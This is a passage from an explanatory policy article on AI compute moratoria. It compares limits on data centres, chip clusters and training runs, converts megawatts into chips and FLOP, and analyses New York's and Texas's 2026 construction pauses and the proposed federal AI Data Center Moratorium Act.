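# What a compute moratorium should target: data centres, AI chip clusters or training runs

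## What can be halted: buildings, chips and training runs

A compute moratorium is a legal halt or cap, temporary or open-ended, on building, holding or using computing capacity for artificial intelligence. "Compute" means computing power and, loosely, the machines that supply it. The proposals of 2026 use different criteria. An order in New York pauses construction based on electrical power, while a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez applies specifically to AI data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would limit any unmonitored facility to the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. Other rules, some of them already law, set limits or duties based on the number of calculations in a training run.

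All of these lines are drawn across one production chain, which begins with electricity and ends with a file of numbers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that AI needs data, algorithms and compute, and that anyone can copy the first two at almost no cost. Hardware is easier to control, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and sellers can refuse to supply. Few firms can make them, and a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

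### From the power supply to the finished model

A data centre is a building or campus that houses and powers computer servers of any kind. Its developer needs land, permits, cooling and a large electricity supply before any server can run. A halt on grid connections or construction therefore stops new capacity for all services that run on servers, including hospital records and film streaming, unless the law makes exceptions. It does not affect sites already in operation, whose owners can still gain computing power by replacing old chips with faster ones if the cooling can handle them.

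A site matters for AI because of its AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The common types are the data-centre graphics processing unit (GPU) and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). A halt on selling or possessing these chips covers those in existing buildings as well as new ones, and it does not affect ordinary servers. But the same chips both train new models and run finished ones, so a chip halt restricts the use of AI as well as its development.

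A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work together on one task. Meta built a typical one to train its language model Llama 3 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes servers of eight H100s, with two servers to a rack, 192 racks to a pod of 3,072 chips, and eight pods in the same building. The cluster had about 24,000 chips in total, and the main training run used up to 16,384 of them. Chips within a pod exchange data at full speed, while the links between pods offer about a seventh of that capacity. A limit on clusters would let Meta own the chips but not network so many of them together.

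The reach of a limit on clusters depends on which machines count as joined. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report large clusters but counted only machines in a single data centre. Distributed training spreads one training run over several sites, whose machines together count as a cluster under Sastry and colleagues' definition but not under the order's.

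A training run is one continuous process of producing or changing a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from data or feedback. Developers begin with pre-training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text, images or sound. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training is further training of an existing model. It includes fine-tuning, which uses a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A cap on training runs stops developers from making models above a certain size, but still lets them use all their chips to run existing models.

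Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute went to inference, which means running a finished model to produce outputs, even though a single training run needs far more compute than a single answer to a user. Much of the effect of a halt on buildings or chips would therefore fall on the use of AI, which a cap on training would not restrict. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked American order and found that both attach duties to training compute and neither attaches any to inference.

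A moratorium on compute can do little after a model has been trained. The finished model is a file, and once a developer releases its parameters for download, nobody can recall the copies. Regulators can still make it expensive to run many copies at once.

### The units: FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The number of FLOP measures how much work is done, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast hardware does it, like distance and speed. Many papers confusingly write "FLOPS" for both. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) explains the difference in an appendix, and notes that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

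The unit of a compute limit should depend on what it restricts. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sketches a regime that limits training a model to 10^27 FLOP and running one to 10^20 FLOP/s. The training limit can be a total because a training run ends. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, so only a rate can limit it at any moment.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce a model, though experts disagree about what to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, because the measured relation between compute and performance is based on it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Their case has since weakened, as the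 *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. The safer definition therefore includes post-training.

### Converting megawatts into chips and FLOP

Construction rules use megawatts, chip rules use chip counts, and training rules use FLOP. Comparing them requires three assumptions about a reference chip, the H100.

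NVIDIA's H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and this much computing power is called one H100-equivalent, the usual unit for comparing chips. NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but that figure is for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a set pattern. Ordinary training uses "dense" calculations, for which the peak is half that, 989 trillion FLOP/s. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, also takes this peak from NVIDIA.

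An H100 chip draws up to 700 W alone and about 1.4 kW with its share of the server and the cooling. *Estimation*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 for the other equipment and by 1.14 for cooling and losses at an average AI site, which gives 1.45 kW. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) recorded at most 8.4 kW from an eight-H100 server rated at 10.2 kW, which gives a lower figure of 1.2 kW per chip with the same cooling factor. A different Epoch AI calculation, for newer equipment at peak load, multiplies the chip's rating by 2.44 and would give 1.7 kW.

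Finally, chips average about 40% of their peak speed during training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Meta reached 38 to 43% with Llama 3, and the much smaller runs behind *Deep Ignorance* reached 56%.

For a site that draws 20 MW in all, the arithmetic is then:

- 20 MW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 14,300 H100s
- 14,300 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s
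- 10^25 FLOP ÷ 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s ≈ 1.75 million seconds, or about 20 days

By the same calculation, 16 H100s deliver 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s and would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Across the full range of power and utilisation figures, the 20-day estimate varies from 12 to 26 days. For comparison, Llama 3 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 16,384 H100s about 67 days at 40% utilisation and require some 23 MW. A site that size is small by present standards. The 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks range from under 50 MW to over 1,000 MW.

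The H100 is an old chip. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that by January 2026 it brought in less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue. NVIDIA says a 100 MW site using its current Rubin generation holds 40,000 chips and delivers 160 × 10^18 dense 16-bit FLOP/s. These are a vendor's figures for a well-tuned installation. Taken at face value, they mean that each chip accounts for 2.5 kW and does the work of four H100s, so a 20 MW site reaches 10^25 FLOP in about 9 days.

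| Hardware | Site power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 22 kW | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 14,300 H100s | 20 MW | 2 days | 20 days | 200 days |
| 8,000 Rubin chips | 20 MW | 22 hours | 9 days | 90 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 140 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

All rows assume 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. Developers can also train with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but much faster to process. At 8 bits, NVIDIA's figure for the 100 MW site rises to 700 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The 20 MW site would need two days for 10^25 FLOP if it still ran at 40% of peak, but that is harder to sustain as the arithmetic speeds up.

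These shifts affect each unit differently. Epoch AI estimates that FLOP/s per watt improves 1.26 times a year, so a limit in megawatts allows twice the computing power after three years. A limit in FLOP allows the same amount of computation, though developers reach it sooner. A limit in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips only in the number format the law uses to define the unit. At 16 bits, four Rubin chips equal 16 H100s. But at 8 bits, the four Rubin chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 14 months, while the 16 H100s would take two and a half years.

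If a rule doesn't define its units precisely, the resulting error can be as large as the improvement from one chip generation to the next. NVIDIA lists 360 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, and 288 × 10^15 for a rack of 72 chips from the next generation, Rubin. The newer rack looks slower apparently because the Blackwell figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip some calculations, and the Rubin figure doesn't. Limits in megawatts can be ambiguous too. "IT power" covers only the computing equipment, and Epoch AI estimates that the whole site needs 20 to 50% more, so a rule that sets a limit of 20 MW must specify which of the two it covers.

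### What a moratorium is for

Supporters want a moratorium for largely unrelated reasons. One is the effect on people who live nearby or share the grid, including higher electricity bills, water use for cooling, and noise. These effects depend on a site's power draw, design and location, not on whether its servers train an AI model or store bank records. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's data have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, close to twice New York City's peak demand, though their average draw is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

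Another reason for a moratorium is concern about jobs, along with the wish for time to legislate before AI spreads further. The evidence on jobs is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment so far, some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, and disagreement among economists about what comes next. It also describes how lawmakers risk choosing badly if they act early and acting too late if they wait for proof, a dilemma that makes a pause attractive. Any effect AI has on employment comes from models in use, so for this purpose total inference capacity matters at least as much as the size of the next training run.

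MIRI's proposal has a third aim, to prevent AI so capable that humans could permanently lose control of it. It would have a coalition led by the United States and China cap training at 10^24 FLOP and gather AI chips into declared, monitored data centres. This aim depends on the capability of the most advanced model anywhere, which a site's noise and water use don't affect.

The purposes can conflict. If a company moves a planned site from a crowded county to an empty one, the first county's residents get everything they wanted, but the danger from advanced AI stays the same. If a treaty gathers a country's chips into fewer places, monitoring becomes easier, but the load on those places grows. The three halts would also end at different times. One could end when the grid has new capacity and fair tariffs, and another when a legislature has passed its law. MIRI's would last until AI development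 can proceed safely, which MIRI says could take decades.

### Four tests for a target

Whether a target covers the right activity depends on the moratorium's purpose and on whether a developer can get the same result another way. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical case in which a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design takes only 10^24 in a design that does more work at inference. A training cap between those figures would stop the first design but permit the second. The amount of compute is also an imperfect sign of danger. Sastry and colleagues warn that some specialised systems, such as military ones, could pose major risks with little compute.

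A moratorium's target should leave out computing that is irrelevant to its purpose. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI compute and all non-AI compute from any controls. The American chip export rules of 2022 tried to draw a similar line by covering data-centre chips and making exceptions for consumer ones, such as those in gaming machines. That line has to be updated as consumer chips grow more powerful. Mistakes do more harm under a moratorium than under a duty to report, because a company caught by mistake loses its project rather than just having to file paperwork.

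Data centres are easier to verify from outside than chips or training runs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff find and size AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, without on-site inspection. The estimates are moderately precise. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 20 MW might well draw 15 or 27 MW, and a regulator would want a meter reading. Chips are harder to count from outside, and satellite images do not show training runs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses tamper-detecting meters that could report a chip's energy use and its traffic with other chips, but these cannot show what the chip is computing.

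A ban on starting new data centres would mainly affect capacity due a year or two later, and chips already in place would keep working. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. That delay matters because computing capacity is growing quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. In Epoch AI's newer series, the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which would mean a tenfold rise in two years. A cap on training could apply to the next run, if someone can enforce it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects sophisticated checks built into chips to take a few years to develop and install widely, and suggests starting with developers' own reports and audit trails that are hard to falsify.

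## Construction pauses defined by electrical power

A state can halt data centres without metering chips, because a large site needs permission from several public bodies and any of them can withhold it. New York did so in July 2026 by suspending environmental permits, and Texas followed in August by suspending new connections to its main power grid. Both pauses cover data centres of every kind, whereas the federal bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez has to distinguish AI data centres from others.

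### New York's Executive Order 62

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026, making New York the first state to pause large data centres. King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, quotes her as saying that progress should not bring higher utility bills, a depleted water supply or noise. By May, developers had asked the state's grid operator to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres, with more than 8 GW of that requested in 2025.

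*New York State E.O. 62*, ISOC LIVE's clause-by-clause summary of the order, gives the definition of a data centre as a facility, or a group of facilities on the same or contiguous sites, that houses servers or telecommunications equipment for storing, processing or distributing data. The order covers data centres that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more. Because of the words "can consume", a 60 MW site is covered even if its developer promises to run it at 45 MW. Contiguous sites count together, so splitting a 90 MW campus into two neighbouring halves does not exempt it.

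Accounts differ on what the 50 MW measures. ISOC LIVE and Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) apply the figure to the servers and associated equipment, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) applies it to the whole facility. By Epoch AI's ratio of whole-site power to IT power, 50 MW of equipment would mean a site of 60 to 75 MW. "Associated components" may well include the cooling, which would close most of that gap, but a developer with a 55 MW site could still argue that the pause doesn't cover it.

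The order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to leave undecided every application for a discretionary permit to build or expand such a site. Officials may refuse a discretionary permit, or attach conditions to it, after weighing the project's merits. Davis Wright Tremaine lists wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits among those the pause may affect. The order doesn't apply to ministerial approvals, which officials must grant to anyone who meets fixed criteria. Davis Polk's examples of these are registrations and coverage under the state's existing general permits for discharges into water.

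The department may also require any applicant to state in writing whether a project involves a data centre. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, think much of the order's effect depends on this clause, because it prevents developers from avoiding the pause by describing a data centre as something else.

The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Its examples include quantum computing, biomedical research and Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium with a supercomputer in Buffalo. The order doesn't set a percentage for "primarily" or require research to be academic or public, so a company that trains experimental AI models could claim that it does research. The examples suggest that officials would resist this claim, but Davis Polk advises clients to check whether an exemption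 applies to them.

The pause also does not apply to projects whose applications the department had determined to be complete before 14 July. Kosek and Lee read the order as not covering renewals of existing permits, though they warn that the department may interpret it more broadly. Local governments can still issue permits as normal, so a developer who needs only zoning approval and a building permit can go ahead with a site of any size. This is why Davis Wright Tremaine says the order is not a blanket ban.

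The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, completes an environmental impact statement on the whole industry, covering energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Lawyers disagree about whether the statement has a deadline. Kosek and Lee write that it is due within 12 months, but they also call the one-year figure a target. Davis Wright Tremaine and the National Law Review find no deadline in the order, and in ISOC LIVE's summary the only 12-month limit applies to a separate report on water withdrawals. The pause is therefore probably open-ended, regardless of what the governor's office expects. In a parallel proceeding on grid connections, the department must hold a technical conference by 31 December 2026 and publish proposals by 12 February 2027.

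Nobody has settled whether the governor had the power to do this. Davis Wright Tremaine lists several open questions, including whether she can suspend permit processing by executive action, whether the order makes rules without the required formal procedure, and whether developers who have already spent heavily have vested rights, which protect a project from later changes in the law.

### The legislature's 20 MW bill

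When Hochul acted, a stricter bill was awaiting her signature. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), which the legislature passed in early June, sets its threshold at a peak demand of 20 MW. For one year, the Department of Environmental Conservation could issue no "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a site above that threshold. The bill therefore blocks registrations, which the order does not. It exempts no institutions except public research bodies, so a hospital group's data centre of that size would have to wait. Projects already under construction could continue, and the bill, like the order, does not stop local permits.

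The bill is looser than the order in one respect. It adds together only facilities "under common ownership or control at the same site", so two unrelated companies could each build 15 MW side by side. ISOC LIVE's summary of the order includes no ownership test.

The difference between a 20 MW and a 50 MW threshold probably matters less than it seems. According to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, 28 large data centres in the grid operator's queue would add 9,682 MW, an average of about 346 MW each. Most of that load would come from projects far above both thresholds. The lower threshold would mainly affect mid-sized projects and larger ones that developers shrink to fit under 50 MW.

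The bill also contains rules that would outlast the pause. Utilities would have to put large data centres in separate rate classes for electricity and water, which would bear the full cost of serving them. The state would have to ensure that these classes are fully in place by June 2030. Sites of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, rising to two thirds in 2035 and 90% in 2040. Developers would have to pay for improvements in the host community, such as heat pumps and broadband, and hold a public hearing there at least three months before any approval.

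The bill would give the department 18 months to finish its environmental impact report but end the pause after 12, so permits could resume six months before the report is due. The order avoids this problem by tying the end of the pause to the study, but developers cannot know when the pause will end.

Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by late November. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reported on 23 November that she had not acted and had until the end of the year, and WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026) described the decision as still pending two days later. She may well sign an altered version. Assemblyman Bill Conrad, who voted for the bill, said in BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026) that he expected her to seek amendments and that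 such negotiations usually run until December.

### Texas and the grid connection

Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on 3 August 2026, after Texas had courted the industry for years. Under his directive (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026), the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, must audit all data centres seeking a connection. No project may advance until they finish, and projects that fail to meet the regulators' requirements will not get a connection.

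The directive sets no megawatt threshold. Troutman Pepper Locke quotes it as covering "all data center projects" in ERCOT's connection process. Requests in that process totalled about 474 GW, which Greenberg Traurig puts at more than five times the grid's record peak demand. Data centres account for some 90% of the new load. Developers are unlikely to build more than a fraction of this. Much of the audit's value may come from separating real projects from speculative ones, particularly since some data centres had failed to answer an earlier state survey about their power and water use.

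A pause on grid connections affects only sites that seek a connection. The directive therefore does not cover a site that generates all its own power and never applies to ERCOT. It also does not cover sites in El Paso or the parts of the Panhandle and East Texas that belong to neighbouring grids.

Abbott partly closed this gap in September. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* reports that he temporarily banned the state from issuing air permits for data centres. A developer would normally need one to burn gas on site. The state's environmental agency may not have fully complied. Freedom Bunker's *Texas Governor-Elect Wants Data Center Pause; White House Says 'Communities' Should Decide* (2026) cites a public-radio report that the agency kept issuing some permits, but this account is second-hand.

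Opponents of the industry thought the Texas measures were weak. Texas agriculture commissioner Sid Miller called the August directive "all hat and no cattle" and asked for legislation instead (The Texas Tribune, 2026). According to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026), critics also complained that Abbott's actions had no clear timeline or means of enforcement and missed most mid-sized projects. The last complaint is hard to reconcile with the directive, which covers "all" projects in the queue. One possible explanation is that Texas's existing rules for large electricity users, which the legislature passed in 2025, apply only to users of 75 MW or more.

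### The November votes and the governors' pledges

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 40 results in favour of new limits or requirements. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected mandatory public hearings on large industrial projects.

Few of these measures were outright bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found at least six places that voted to prohibit construction, although a headline said all ten states had done so. In Ohio, which had about half of the measures, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported votes of 76% for a ban in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard. Elsewhere, voters chose temporary pauses, some for 180 days, or the right to approve large projects themselves. The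 most common measure capped electrical demand, typically at 25 MW.

Critics of these caps say they are difficult to measure, rest on outdated figures for the size of an average facility and may be lower than the level at which utilities treat a customer as large. Supporters can reply that a line of 20 to 25 MW roughly separates the data centres people are used to from the much larger campuses they object to. That is a reasonable basis for a local planning rule, though it is a weak guide to how any particular site affects its neighbours.

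Voters in one Kansas community defined their ban by water use instead of electrical power. The ten-year ban covers any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons (about 380,000 litres) of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

Three Democrats who won governorships on the same day had also promised pauses. None had taken office by late November, so their pledges were not yet in force.

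- **Texas.** Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott, promised an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes what she calls "real protections", as Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, reports. She takes office on 19 January 2027. John Hall of the Houston Advanced Research Center told Texas Public Radio that extending the existing pause is largely within a governor's authority. Her plans to end tax breaks and give communities more control will probably need the votes of a state Senate that Republicans still hold.
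- **Georgia.** Keisha Lance Bottoms promised a temporary halt to new construction while the state assesses the effects on electricity bills, communities and the environment, according to UA.News' *Winners of US gubernatorial elections promise to limit data centers*.
- **Ohio.** Amy Acton supports a conditional moratorium. Developers could still build if they covered all utility costs, employed union labour and met environmental standards, which makes her proposal closer to a licence with conditions than to a halt.

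Texas matters most because it is due to host a quarter of the planned American AI build-out, according to an estimate cited by Bickerton.

### Why permits are easy to enforce

Most regulation requires officials to find violations and prove them. Under a pause on permits, however, the developer has to apply to the state, and the project cannot lawfully begin if the state does nothing. New York needed no new inspectors because the Department of Environmental Conservation already receives the applications and can now ask each applicant whether the project is a data centre.

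It is also hard to cheat, because a 100 MW site covers a large area, employs hundreds of builders and needs a substation, so a developer can't build one in secret. Lenders are reluctant to finance construction without permits. The state can act more directly by refusing a grid connection, since the building cannot run its servers without electricity. Utilities meter large customers for billing, so the state can check whether a site that promised to stay under the power threshold has done so.

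### Where the pauses leak

The simplest way to avoid a power threshold is to build below it. Davis Polk tells clients to consider whether they can restructure their projects to fit under 50 MW. BTPM's *Hochul* (2026) describes a plan for a 300 MW data centre at a former coke works in Tonawanda, near Buffalo. Six sites of 49 MW each would draw almost the same power and could all escape the order, provided they were not next to one another. Splitting a project costs money, since each site needs its own land, connection and local approvals, so the threshold does deter some construction. But at 1.4 kW per chip, a 49 MW site could still power 35,000 H100s, about twice as many as Meta used for its main Llama 3 training run.

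Developers can avoid a pause that works only through the grid by generating their own power on site. This workaround is less useful in New York, where a gas plant would itself need an air permit. Leaving self-powered data centres out of a pause makes sense if the aim is lower bills, because they put little or no load on the public grid. It makes less sense if the aim is to protect neighbours, who have to live with the noise and exhaust of a power station as well as the cooling fans.

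Some sites need no discretionary permit from the state. A developer who converts an old factory with existing water and sewer connections might need only local approvals and a registration. New York's bill would cover a project that needs a registration, but neither the bill nor the order would cover one that needs only local permits. The decision then falls to a town board, which may want the tax revenue or lack the staff to judge a complex proposal.

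The largest omission is existing capacity. More than 130 data centres operate in New York and continue to draw power and water as before. The National Law Review predicts that such restrictions will make working sites more valuable, because their owners will face less new competition and can charge higher rents. A pause therefore partly benefits the companies that built first.

### Bills, water and noise

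Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills. A utility may build new lines and substations for them and spread the cost over all its customers. If a project is then cancelled, those customers can be left paying for equipment that nobody uses. And when demand grows faster than supply, the wholesale price of power rises for everyone. A pause keeps utilities from making new commitments to serve data centres while it lasts. A threshold in megawatts suits this purpose because the cost of serving a large customer depends heavily on its peak demand.

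But a pause doesn't change who pays, and the same costs return when it ends unless the state has rewritten its tariffs. New York's bill would assign those costs to large data centres, while the order only tells regulators to consider a fund that developers would pay into. Texas had begun to address the problem directly before its pause. *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026), from the Office of the Texas Governor, records a June instruction that data centres fully fund their electrical infrastructure.

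A state could adopt such tariffs without halting construction. The best argument for also pausing construction is that drafting the tariffs takes time, and developers would meanwhile rush to get approvals under the old rules and might then claim vested rights. This supports a short pause with a firm date for the new tariffs, but New York's order sets no firm date for ending the pause or for introducing the tariffs.

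A pause's benefit to electricity bills also depends on whether the state shares a power market with others. New York and most of Texas each have their own grid operator, so keeping a data centre out of the state relieves local demand. Ohio shares a market with all or part of a dozen other states, including Pennsylvania. If a developer moves a project from Ohio to Pennsylvania, Ohio avoids some of the cost of local power lines, but its residents may still pay more for power.

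Electrical demand is a poor guide to water use, which depends mainly on the method of cooling. Some sites evaporate large volumes of water, while others recirculate the same coolant and lose very little. Cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity, so a threshold in megawatts can count against a design that saves water. The Kansas limit in gallons per day is much better suited to limiting water use. New York's bill would still require large data centres to prevent harm to local water supplies, and it mentions closed-loop cooling as one way to do so.

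Noise depends on the fans, the generators and the distance to the nearest homes. A 19 MW site beside a row of houses could disturb more people than a 300 MW campus among fields, yet both of New York's power thresholds would exempt the smaller site. BTPM quotes Cheryl Cortes, who lives near a proposed site in Genesee County, as saying that berms, trees and fences cannot stop infrasound, which is too low in pitch for people to hear clearly. The impact report under the bill would include noise measurements at intervals from each property line out to half a mile. Local governments could use such measurements to set decibel limits and minimum distances from homes, which would protect residents from sites of any size.

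## Separating AI data centres from ordinary ones

A threshold in megawatts may suit a law about electricity bills, but Senator Sanders and Representative Ocasio-Cortez also want to slow AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Sanders's office, presents the proposed act as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity.

A law can identify AI sites by what their computers do or by how the sites are built, and the bill relies on both. Use is closer to the sponsors' concerns, but it can change quickly and inspectors can't see it from outside. Design is shown in the construction plans, but it is only indirect evidence of AI use, because other kinds of computing also need dense power and liquid cooling.

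### The bill's two tests

Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), numbered S. 4214, a site counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests:

- **Use test:** the site develops or runs AI models "at scale".
- **Physical test:** the site's power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW, and it can either deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

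H.R. 9442, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same operative wording. The use test has no power threshold, and neither version defines "at scale".

The physical test is more exact. The liquid must flow to individual components or surround the hardware, so using chilled water to cool the air in a server hall, as many ordinary sites do, isn't enough. A summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), mentions only "high-performance server racks or liquid cooling systems", which sounds much broader.

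Even so, the wording could cover sites that have little to do with AI. One dense rack may be enough for a site to qualify, so a bank with 25 MW of ordinary servers and a single 20 kW rack would arguably own an AI data centre. The definition also doesn't require the 20 MW to power computers, so read literally it includes a steelworks with one liquid-cooled server rack. A court would probably reject that reading because a steelworks is not a data centre in the ordinary sense of the term.

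### Why AI chips need dense racks and liquid cooling

A rack of ordinary business servers typically draws 5 to 10 kW. A rack of AI chips draws more because each chip uses a lot of power and designers pack the chips tightly. They do this because chips working on one task exchange data constantly, and short copper cables carry it more cheaply than long optical ones.

Two servers with eight H100 chips each draw about 20.4 kW at their full rating, just above the bill's threshold. Each rack in Meta's Llama 3 cluster holds two such servers. A current rack of 72 Rubin chips accounts for about 180 kW by NVIDIA's figures, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the rack alone probably draws well over 100 kW.

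| Contents of one rack | Approximate power | Usual cooling | At least 20 kW? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business servers | 5–10 kW | Air | No |
| One eight-H100 server | 10 kW | Air | No |
| Two eight-H100 servers | 20.4 kW | Air | Barely |
| 72 Rubin chips | Over 100 kW | Liquid | Yes |

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. If the coolant warms by 15 °C, removing 100 kW from one rack takes about 5.5 cubic metres of air every second but only 1.6 litres of water, because water holds roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. Forcing that much air through a single cabinet would take very powerful fans, so designers pipe liquid to the chips instead.

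Rack power and liquid cooling therefore distinguish the newest AI hardware from ordinary servers by a wide margin. They are less useful for identifying H100s, which a developer can spread out and cool with air. The bill's 20 kW threshold may also become outdated. A rack full of the most powerful general-purpose processors can already exceed it, and the bill has no procedure for raising it as ordinary servers become denser.

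### Three sites under the physical test

A 30 MW cryptocurrency mine that submerges its machines in tanks of non-conducting fluid, as some mines do, would meet the liquid-cooling condition. It would legally be an AI data centre, and its owner could not expand it, even though Bitcoin-mining chips perform one fixed calculation and cannot run AI models.

Including cryptocurrency mines in the bill does little to slow AI, though it would limit growth in electricity demand, which also concerns the sponsors. Supporters could argue that a mine's large grid connection makes it easy to convert to AI. But the bill would probably prevent the conversion even if it didn't cover mines, because the result would be a new AI data centre.

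The largest supercomputers at American national laboratories would also meet the physical test, because they draw more than 20 MW and circulate liquid to their processors. Unlike New York's order, the bill has no exemption for research or government, so a laboratory that uses its machine to model the climate could not replace it with a better one. There is some reason to cover these machines, since many contain GPUs that can also train AI models. Still, a law aimed at commercial AI could easily exempt public laboratories and require them to report large training runs.

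The physical test can also miss a site built entirely for AI. A developer could fill an air-cooled hall with H100s and put only one eight-chip server in each rack. No rack could receive 20 kW and no liquid would touch the hardware, so the hall would fail the physical test at any size, and the bill would cover it only through the use test. At 100 MW, the hall would hold about 71,000 H100s. The developer would need twice as many racks as in Meta's layout, more floor space and longer cables. Spreading out the chips is harder with newer hardware, because a 72-chip rack gets much of its speed from the short links inside it.

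### What "at scale" gains and loses

The use test also covers sites below 20 MW. A 15 MW site could power about 10,700 H100s, enough to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in roughly 27 days, but it falls outside the physical test however dense its racks are. The use test would also still apply if chip designers found a way to run large models on cooler hardware.

Defining AI data centres by "scale" leaves it unclear who has to stop building, because the word could refer to the number of chips, the size of the models or the number of people who use them. A hospital group that reads a million scans a year with 50 chips is small by its number of chips but large by the number of people it serves. Cloud companies may also not know how much of the work on their servers is AI, because they rent those servers to customers.

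The bill doesn't tell any agency to define the phrase, so courts would have to settle its meaning case by case. Lenders probably wouldn't wait for those rulings, because a bank could lose its money if a judge halted a project. They would have good reason to avoid any site with a substantial number of AI chips, and the moratorium would then affect more construction than the bill requires.

The use test is also hard to apply to new buildings, since an unfinished site is not yet in use. A court would probably consider the intended use, because the test would otherwise do little to stop new construction. But a developer can declare one purpose and switch to another after the building opens.

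Congress could reduce the uncertainty by defining "at scale" as a number of H100-equivalents. It could also set conditions on both use and size. *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data* (Saxena, 2026) describes another federal bill, which would make operators report a site's environmental effects if it supports AI at scale and exceeds 50 MW. Those conditions would exclude the cryptocurrency mine, which does no AI work, and the hospital group, whose site is too small.

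The reporting law's narrower definition also leaves out more AI. Saxena mentions a data centre under construction in Vernon, California, whose developer has secured 49.5 MW, just under the reporting threshold. The moratorium would apply to it if it had dense racks or liquid cooling. A narrow definition does less damage in a reporting law, where the public loses some information about an omitted site, than in a moratorium, where the omitted site gets built.

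### When several buildings count as one

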